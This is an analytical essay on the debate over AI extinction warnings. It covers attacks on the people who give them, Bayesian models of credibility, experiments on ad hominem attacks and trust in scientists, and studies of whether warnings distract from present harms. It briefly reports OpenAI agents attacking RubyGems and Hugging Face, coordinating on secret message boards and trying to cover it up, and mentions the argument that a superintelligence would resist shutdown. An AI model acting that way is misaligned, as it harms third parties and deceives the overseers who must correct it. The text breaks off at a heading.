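| An unreleased model is too dangerous to sell | The company and anyone it lets in | A great deal |
| AI agents broke into another company | The victim and outside investigators | Little |
| A superintelligence would resist being switched off | Anyone can examine the argument, though nobody can yet run the test | Little |
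| The chance of extinction is 10% | Nobody can check the number, but listeners can ask for the reasons | Somewhat, and less once the speaker gives reasons |

The hacking incidents of 2026 fall in the second row. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a code repository that programmers use worldwide. OpenAI then confirmed the attack but insisted that the agents' actions were "benign". Because OpenAI had good reason to play the episode down, its confirmation is more credible than a boast would be. A listener who believes that Amodei wants a cartel can accept that the break-ins happened without trusting him.

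METR's finding about the speed-up at Anthropic is closer to the first row, because outsiders cannot see much of the evidence. Sacks is entitled to ask how independent METR is, and readers of its report would benefit from a list of its connections to Anthropic. But that list alone would not show that the measurement is wrong.

Most people cannot check technical evidence themselves, but they benefit when someone with the opposite interest can. OpenAI and Nvidia would both profit from exposing an exaggeration by Anthropic, so a claim that has survived their engineers' scrutiny deserves more trust than one that only Anthropic's engineers have seen.

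### A funded movement or a cult

In September 2026 a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei as one of the people who built its network. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes the memo as an attempt to make effective altruists look like a fringe cult. The memo accuses them of putting "shrimp over families" and lists veganism, abortion and rights for digital minds, without tying any of these directly to Amodei. Some Democrats also dislike the movement, and one donor told the reporters its beliefs were "crazy".

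Amodei says he is not a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says she does not identify with the term. Still, the connections are real. Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety, and two of the largest donors to AI safety work, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, have invested in Anthropic. Both say they invested to help steer the company.

Parker Thayer, a researcher who follows such funding, used these connections to explain why Coxon's resignation post spread so fast. He said accounts belonging to "AI doomers" had amplified it in its first minutes, and he took this as the start of a well-funded campaign to help Democrats regulate AI. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, quotes Musk's reply to Thayer that the groundwork for this "psy op" had long been in preparation. By that weekend, however, Musk was agreeing with calls for a slowdown. Sacks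 also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

Thayer's finding fits a planned campaign and spontaneous sharing equally well. People who already fear AI follow one another online and would share a dramatic resignation within minutes even if nobody asked them to. Messages sent before the post, or payments for sharing it, would help distinguish the two explanations. Even proof of a campaign would not show that the warning is false, because people also plan publicity for true claims.

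The charge has a better version, which concerns independence. If 20 experts sign a warning, readers naturally count 20 opinions. But the signatories may share friends, funders and favourite books, in which case they are also likely to share mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasters all correlate with one another at *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

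independent forecasters. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about two. Pinker made a related point in 2023 when he noted that the community worried about AI shares members, as well as habits of thought, with the rationalist and effective altruist movements.

This is a good reason to discount the number of signatures on an open letter. It matters less for the surveys, because their median does not depend on AI safety enthusiasts. It does not apply to evidence, which is no weaker when it comes from someone with eccentric opinions on other subjects.

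The pro-AI side is funded too. The notes to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* link to a report that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry. They also link to a May 2026 essay in which Wright accuses the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China. The argument from independence applies equally to commentators who are funded by the same industry and all find its products safe.

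### Failed predictions and crying wolf

In his March 2026 essay on doomers, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says their predictions have been "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock compares their method to Harry Potter fan fiction, a genre in which Yudkowsky has written. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, made the complaint more politely at a conference in late 2024, saying that safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies keep releasing systems that do not end the world.

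Mock's best example is political. He argues that doomers spent years modelling what machines might do and gave little thought to how impulsive officials would react to a technology they had heard was a turning point in history. When Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use his AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus considers full of loopholes. Marcus adds that predictions of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and made governments want their products. These are serious criticisms of a political strategy, but they do not count against the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Marcus himself fears that the public will no longer listen "when true AGI does arrive".

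Failed predictions of catastrophe by a specific date are hard to find among prominent people who warn about AI risk. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause and did not forecast a disaster by any date, and neither did the extinction statement two months later. Critics often cite GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release, but the company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might be 5 to 20 years away, a forecast that cannot fail until 2043. Calls for strict rules on models that later proved harmless are easier to find. Such a rule can be a mistake, but people can ask for it because they think disaster is possible, without predicting that it will happen.

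Critics can fairly answer that leaving the date out of a warning makes it too easy for the person who gives it to avoid being proved wrong. Yudkowsky, for example, has repeatedly declined to say when he expects AI to cause human extinction.

A stated probability with a deadline can at least lose credibility as time passes, although the loss may be small. Imagine a listener who trusts two forecasters equally. One gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and the other 0.1%. If humanity is still there after ten years, the listener's trust in the more worried forecaster should fall from 50% to

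0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%.

Now suppose the worried forecaster had said 70% within three years. Survival would cut the listener's trust in her to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.999), or about 23%. Each year without a catastrophe should therefore reduce trust in the most alarmed forecasters a good deal, but barely change trust in the moderately worried ones. "The world hasn't ended yet" is a fair retort to someone who expected it to end by now, but few of the people who hear this retort expected that.

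Nobody could confirm a prediction of extinction afterwards, so it makes more sense to check what each side expected to happen before then. The sceptics have done badly on this measure. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has collected Pinker's doubts about further progress from 2019, 2022 and 2023. During the 2022 debate, Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker did not. GPT-4 answered the question easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that the models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. By September 2026 OpenAI was claiming that one of its unreleased models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the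 most famous open questions in mathematics.

Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the quotations, but a record from the time supports his account of who held which view. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled that Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

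Marcus's own list of AI's limits, which he drafted in the summer of 2025 and published with his March essay, has held up unevenly. He wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models act without human intervention. A year later about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, coordinated the attack on message boards they had secretly built, and tried to cover it up. He also saw no evidence that the models could outdo human scientists at anything but menial work, which is harder to maintain after the Navier–Stokes claim, if that proof is correct. His main prediction, that AGI would not arrive within two to three years, remains open until 2028.

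These failures make rapid progress more believable and should make listeners less willing to accept a sceptic's assurance that some ability is decades away. They do not show that capable systems will turn against people. That claim needs separate evidence, because someone who is wrong about how fast AI improves can still be right that it will stay controllable.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

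At about 3:45 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to the authorities, he had smashed its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside.

Between January and March, the suspect published six long posts about AI online. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he warned that AI would cause human extinction and praised the warrior as someone "willing to kill" for his ideas. Police found a document on him that referred to "our impending extinction" and named AI executives. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* quotes the document's statement that he needed to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill.

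He had little connection to organised activism. About two years earlier, he had joined the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and he had posted 34 messages there. In December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that the group bans people who call for violence. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) first described him as an apparent follower of the group and later added PauseAI's statement that he had no other involvement. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack.

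Altman published a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would deter another attacker. He wrote that fear of AI was "justified" but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also mentioned an "incendiary" article about him, evidently a critical profile in *The New Yorker*. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* reported that Altman said he regretted his choice of words after a journalist objected that this seemed to blame the press for the attack.

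By 14 April Moreno-Gama faced state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, and federal charges over the incendiary device, according to SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026). Federal prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism. No court had yet tested their evidence.

Critics soon blamed prominent doomers. In a debate recorded within days, the investor Steven Balik called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" (Shapira, *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*). Balik's evidence was a 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky said governments should enforce an international ban, with an airstrike on an illegal data centre if necessary. The policy is extreme, and a reader can reject it as reckless, but Yudkowsky was proposing action by states, not inviting individuals to use violence.

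Abrams makes a more careful version of the charge, which doesn't depend on anyone having called for violence. She argues that people who believe the end is near tolerate more risk and feel less bound by ordinary moral rules. She points to Theodore Kaczynski, who justified a long bombing campaign as necessary to save humanity from technology, and to the Zizians, a cult-like group that police have linked to six deaths and whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. She finds the same apocalyptic thinking in the Islamic State and on the far right. She concludes cautiously that apocalyptic talk about AI "may be worsening" a real trend.

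Moreno-Gama, if he did what prosecutors allege, gave human extinction as his reason, so it would be foolish to deny any connection between the idea and the attack. But his case cannot show whether the warnings made him violent or he was already inclined to violence and looked for a cause to justify it. Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* noted that it was still unclear what had triggered his decision to act. One case also cannot show how often such warnings lead to violence. Millions of people have heard that AI may kill everyone, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare otherwise similar people who had and had not heard the warnings, and they would need an enormous sample because attacks are so rare.

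People also find patterns too quickly. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a gun near the same house, and early reports called it a second attack on Altman. OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with him.

Whether a warning inspires violence is irrelevant to its truth but relevant to how people should phrase it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, gave one of the firmest responses to the attack in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He condemned it without exceptions and asked his allies to stop calling AI developers "evil" or "murderers", even if they believe it. He also told them not to say that the companies had brought the violence on themselves. This is sensible advice, because such language doesn't help a listener judge the risk.

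### Attacks on sceptics

As Mowshowitz describes, some people who fear AI call the staff of AI companies mass murderers or child murderers to try to make their work shameful. Others accuse anyone who praises a company of trying to win its favour, and he says he has been a target himself. He writes that people who say they fear extinction are sincere, and so are most of those who say they are calm. He also quotes a post by Marcus, who said an investor had called for violence against him.

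The label "AI risk denier", used in The Nation's headline, discredits sceptics much as "doomer" discredits people who worry about AI. It suggests that sceptics reject settled science, like people who deny that the climate is warming. But there is no settled science on whether AI will cause extinction, and about half of the surveyed researchers put the risk below 10%. The label fits better when someone refuses to look at an event that has already happened. When the computer scientist Timnit Gebru was asked to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she answered that she would not waste her time explaining that the Cookie Monster isn't real. The attack did happen, though the account of it may have been too dramatic.

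The best-known quarrel of this kind began in September 2026, when Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter, dismissing such debates as a spectator sport and denying that he had attacked anyone personally. He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, because any mind is good at some problems and bad at others. He also argued that AI takeover scenarios confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate.

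Alexander answered the argument about intelligence at length. He wrote that AI systems that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others, and cited research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He added that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has several dimensions. He also called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duelling is illegal.

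Pinker's past forecasts are fair to criticise, since he made them in public and they failed. Attacks on his honour are irrelevant, because they cannot tell readers whether an intelligent machine would want power, the question that most divides him and Alexander. The two men are closer on practical matters than their letters suggest. According to a summary of Pinker's letter in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he wants independent oversight and human control. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow down.

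## Does attacking the messenger change what the public believes?

Most listeners have to take warnings about AI on trust, so an attack on the speaker can change what they believe even if it refutes none of the speaker's arguments. Experiments on other scientific subjects suggest that accusing a scientist of a financial motive lowers belief in her claims, while calling her incompetent has little effect. Nobody appears to have run the same experiments on warnings about AI.

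### How an attack weakens a warning

Take a listener who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that AI is gravely dangerous. A researcher then warns him that it is. He thinks she would say so with probability 0.8 if the danger were real, and with probability 0.2 if it were not, since she could be mistaken or enjoy the attention. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, his belief should rise to

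(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%.

A critic now persuades him that the researcher's employer profits from alarm, and that she would give the warning with probability 0.7 even if there were no danger. The same warning then lifts his belief only to

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.95 × 0.7) = 0.04 / 0.705 ≈ 5.7%.

The critic has removed almost all of the warning's force without addressing the evidence about AI. That force depends on how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't, and this ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.1. Most common charges against people who warn about AI work this way, because greed, irrationality and loyalty to a cult would each explain why someone sounded the alarm whether or not the danger was real.

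The calculation also shows that such an attack can bring the listener back to 5% but no lower, unless he thinks the researcher is *more* likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, which critics rarely allege. Anthropic's commercial motives therefore don't justify concluding that AI must be safe.

A second warning can repair the damage if the charge against the first speaker does not cover the second. If another researcher, whom the listener trusts as much as he originally trusted the first, independently reaches the same conclusion, his belief rises from 5.7% to about 19%. But if he thinks both belong to a movement whose members would warn regardless, his belief after both warnings is only 6.4%. Discrediting a whole movement is therefore much more efficient than discrediting its members one at a time.

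### Warnings that cost the speaker something

An opportunist will readily give a warning that is free or profitable, but is less likely to give one that costs her a job. Say the researcher has to resign in order to speak, and the listener thinks she would do that with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. His belief then rises to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.025 / 0.12 ≈ 21%.

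The critic's attack makes her less likely to speak in either case, but it deters the opportunist more. The ratio is now 5, so the warning is slightly stronger evidence than before.

This is why it matters whether Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a real sacrifice. If someone had orchestrated it, as David Sacks suggested, and Coxon could expect a reward, then he gave up less than it seemed. When Sacks challenged Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, he was in effect demanding that they make a sacrifice to back up their warnings too.

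A sacrifice shows that a speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Someone who would believe in the danger regardless of the evidence might resign with probability 0.5 whether or not the danger was real, and the resignation would then leave the listener's belief at 5%. A resignation therefore answers the charge of profiteering well but does little to answer the charge of irrationality. All these probabilities are invented, and no experiment seems to have measured how much more persuasive a speaker's sacrifice makes a warning about AI.

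### Experiments on attacks against scientists

Listeners don't do these sums, but some of their reactions resemble the results. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) tested six kinds of attack on 439 American college students, and then on 199 adults from across the country. Each participant read 12 short scientific claims, mixed in with others that disguised the purpose of the study. Every claim came from a named "Dr." Six of the 12 stood alone, and a different attack followed each of the other six.

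One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Depending on the version, participants then learned that the scientist had used no control group, had invented data, had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years, or had a degree from a university with very low standards. They rated each claim on a six-point scale. The table gives the average loss of support compared with the same claim on its own.

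| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist invented data for this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist invented data for an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

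The differences among the first four attacks were too small to be reliable, and the last two had no detectable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected criticism of the data to do more damage than a purely personal attack, but pointing out a consultancy contract hurt a claim about as much as pointing out a missing control group.

Their explanation is that people care more about a scientist's integrity than her ability. That may be right, but a careful listener should also put less trust in a sloppy scientist's claims. The attacks also differed in how solid they sounded, because official investigators had established the misconduct, whereas the sloppiness was only the opinion of colleagues. So the experiment is better evidence that charges about money work than that charges of incompetence fail.

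If the results carry over to AI, accusing a cautious expert of profiteering should harm her more than calling her a "doomer", which mainly questions her judgement. But the conditions were unusually favourable to the attacks. Barnes and colleagues chose fictitious or unfamiliar claims so that nobody would have a firm opinion about them, and they presented each conflict of interest as fact. People who read about AI usually know something about it already, and whoever makes the accusation may have interests of their own.

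An Austrian experiment resembled political conflict more closely. Egelhofer (2023), in *How Politicians' Attacks on Science Communication Influence Public Perceptions*, showed 548 people the Twitter page of an invented politician who had shared news stories about two studies, one on electric cars and one on women in leadership. In one version, the politician added comments such as "it is hardly news that scientists lie". In another, the politician attacked journalists instead, and a third version contained no attack.

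The attacks on scientists hardly affected trust in them, which averaged 4.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.95 among people who saw no attack. Belief in the two findings did not change reliably either. Trust in the politician fell most, averaging 3.05 among participants who saw either kind of attack and 3.71 among those who saw none. Participants who were very hostile to elites, however, trusted the politician more after the attacks. They also seemed to believe the research less, though this second result was only marginally significant and the sample was small for such a comparison.

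The two experiments are compatible. Barnes's participants learned a specific, damaging fact about one scientist, while Egelhofer's participants read vague abuse of scientists in general from a politician they had never heard of. Egelhofer expects that trust in an individual scientist is easier to damage. President Trump's posts about a "hoax" resemble the abuse in her experiment, except that his supporters know and trust him. Sacks's claim that METR is "intertwined" with Anthropic's investors and staff is more like the consultancy contract, so it is probably more damaging than Trump's posts with an undecided audience.

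### How far the public trusts AI scientists

An attack on motives should work best when listeners already have doubts, and Americans have more doubts about AI scientists than about other scientists. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a national panel of adults, who rated scientists on 13 qualities from 1 to 5. The panel rated climate scientists in November 2023, and rated AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and February 2025. A selection of the scores is below, and higher is always more favourable.

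| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Do not cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating of AI scientists to worry about unintended consequences, which they classify under prudence. AI scientists did score lowest on unintended consequences. But in 2025 they trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness (0.59 points) than on unintended consequences (0.52), and by only 0.11 on cutting corners. The public seems to consider AI scientists capable but to be unsure of their intentions. If so, they are vulnerable to the kind of attack that worked in Barnes's experiments.

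Some of the worry about consequences applies to all science. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports a survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that science creates unintended consequences and replaces old problems with new ones, and 29% disagreed. The public rates AI scientists worse on this concern than scientists in general.

Politics had much less to do with ratings of AI scientists than with ratings of other scientists. On the combined scale, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Ideology accounted for 2% of the variation in ratings of AI scientists and 31% for climate scientists. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests in which people react to a message moment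 by moment. In August 2026, a case for safety rules still appealed to both conservatives and liberals in these tests.

That could change, because the ratings predate Trump's "hoax" posts by 19 months and scientists can lose a party's trust through the actions of others. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that when Trump supporters learned that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden, they trusted *Nature* much less and American scientists in general a little less. The loss may be hard to reverse. According to PsyPost, researchers tried five short messages to raise conservatives' trust in scientists, including one that presented scientists as patriotic and traditional, and none worked. A critic who convinces conservatives that AI safety is a Democratic project could therefore do lasting damage.

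It is less clear what the ratings mean for safety researchers, because the panel rated "AI scientists", a term that covers both the people who build these systems and those who warn about them. Many listeners may not tell the two apart. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that Americans know little about how science works and often cannot name a living scientist. Someone who does not distinguish the two groups could believe that AI scientists cause unintended consequences, which is close to what safety researchers say, and for that reason distrust a safety researcher who says it.

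People do distinguish independent scientists from AI companies when a question offers both. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked adults who should decide how advanced AI develops. They put international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of the companies that build it. This distinction should help university researchers if the audience hears where they work, but it helps safety staff at Anthropic or OpenAI less, because any public distrust of their companies' leaders may extend to them.

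### Does agreement among experts protect a warning?

A claim is harder to dismiss as one person's self-interest when most scientists in the field agree with it. Communicators on other subjects have relied on this for years. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food, in which participants learned how widely scientists agree. A single message raised people's estimate of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in the scientific claim by only 0.12.

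Two experiments have applied the method to AI, though to build support for the technology. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), published in *Science Communication*, found that messages about scientific agreement led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. This perception strengthened their hopes and favourable beliefs about AI, which increased their support for AI research and their willingness to tell others. Hope played the larger part among people who thought scientists work well together, while beliefs played the larger part among those who did not.

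An indirect effect like this can appear even when average support barely changes, so it does not show that the messages made the public much more supportive of AI. It also does not show that a message about expert agreement on danger would make people more worried, because these messages worked partly through hope, and a warning of extinction offers little hope.

A more basic difficulty for cautious experts is that AI researchers disagree about how likely extinction is. An honest consensus message would have to be more modest, for example that most researchers surveyed want more work on safety, or that most of the specialists in Field's survey thought catastrophic risks should concern technical researchers. Such a message is less dramatic, but critics could not easily dismiss it as marketing for Anthropic.

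People can hold scientists' agreement against them even when the report of it is true. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), which describes a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people who hear about a consensus on climate change also draw conclusions about the character of climate scientists. A listener who already thinks AI safety is a cult could take agreement among its members as further proof.

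### What a test of the word "doomer" would measure

No published randomised study appears to have tested the effect of the word "doomer", or of the charge that people who warn about AI are fear-mongering. Both sides are therefore guessing when they say how much damage the label does.

Such a test would not be hard to design. Four groups would read the same warning from an expert. The first would read nothing else, the second would also read a comment calling her a doomer, the third would also read that she spreads fear for profit, and the fourth would also read a criticism of her argument. A fifth group would read neither the warning nor any attack. Barnes's experiments had no group like the fifth, so they cannot show whether an attack only cancels the effect of a claim or leaves people more sceptical than if they had never heard it.

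All five groups would estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Those who read the warning would also estimate how likely the expert would be to give it if AI were safe, the figure that rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in the calculation above. If "doomer" lowered belief in a catastrophe without changing that figure, it would be doing so in some other way, perhaps by making people embarrassed to agree with her. The researchers should also measure trust in the attacker, since Egelhofer's politician lost more trust from the attacks than the scientists did.

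*Toward an experimental account of argumentation* describes the hypothesis that a personal attack seems less unreasonable when it looks like a legitimate question about the speaker's authority. If so, asking "Who pays her?" could do more harm than calling her a "doomer", which many listeners will recognise as an insult.

The main expense would be recruiting participants. About 100 people per group would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the effect that the conflict of interest had on Barnes's students. A single word might have a quarter of that effect, and detecting it would take about 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 in all. Researchers on other subjects are already planning similar experiments. *Preregistration* (2026) describes a large study that will compare 20 ways of strengthening trust in climate scientists against a single control group.

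Attitudes to AI also seem changeable enough for a study to detect an effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a positive account of AI's effect on the environment, and support for regulation fell. Questioning people again some weeks after they read an attack would show whether its effect lasts. It would not measure the effect of repetition, though, and people who follow this debate have read the word "doomer" many times.

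## Do warnings of extinction change beliefs in experiments?

Reading or hearing a warning of catastrophe from AI makes people somewhat more worried about AI, at least when researchers question them a few minutes later. Experiments have not reliably found that such warnings make people care less about the harms AI does today, an effect that critics of the warnings often expect.

### The distraction hypothesis

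The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that catastrophic risks cannot be ruled out.

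Some critics think companies encourage the distraction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to unwelcome science by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

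*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into two steps: talk of existential risk has certain effects, and those effects distract from present harms. It finds weaknesses in both. For instance, if the alleged effect is hype and investment, the release of ChatGPT explains them more simply, and more investment in AI need not distract anyone from its harms. But the paper accepts that talk of extinction could distract from present harms if the talk were very abstract, dealt only with future systems and explicitly played down current harms. It names Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, a former executive at Meta, among the critics who make the argument.

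The hypothesis could be true of individuals, who might worry less about bias after hearing about extinction. It could also be true of institutions, which have limited money and time. The experiments test it only for individuals.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

The main test is by the Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), who ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. No one took part in more than one experiment.

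Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about existential threats from AI. Another read five about immediate dangers, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

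Participants in the three experiments then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions: how capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how people who had read the existential headlines differed from the control group.

| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
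|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
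| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass that threshold by chance, so they raised the p-values to account for the number of tests.

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. A difference of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one point on a five-point scale while the rest stay where they were. In the third experiment, which used a longer scale, the effect was too small to remain statistically significant after the adjustment.

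Nine of the ten differences are positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts negative ones for immediate harms. The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment did not repeat it. Based on the third experiment's unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the true difference there probably lay between about −0.2 and +0.4. That range excludes a drop as large as the one in the second experiment but not a small one. Hoes and Gilardi write in the body of the paper that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than the title's "do not distract".

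The control group read nothing, so any difference could come from the existential content or from thinking about AI for a few minutes. Simply thinking about AI may explain why readers in the first experiment also saw it as more capable of immediate harm.

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them. But none of the three main questions measured how worried they were, and a person can fear extinction more than misinformation while thinking it far less likely. Participants rated the potential impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, which is strange if they had human extinction in mind.

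### Newsrooms and legislatures

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That is a fair reading of her data on individuals, who can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either. But front-page space is limited, so an editor who puts extinction there has to leave out another story.

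A parliamentary committee might plan to spend ten days of AI hearings on discrimination and fraud, then give three of them to extinction after a week of alarming headlines. If its members were still as concerned about discrimination as before, a survey would find no distraction, even though present harms had lost 30% of the committee's time. The headlines could instead persuade the committee to meet for 15 days, and present harms might then lose no time. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and news stories over several years.

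*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, concluding that the Zurich results are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

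Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, once accepted the distraction argument. He responded to the Zurich paper by saying publicly that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also doubts the institutional version of the argument. He argues that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to work together. His examples are suggestive, but nobody has yet counted how often this happens.

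### The "Doomsday" packet

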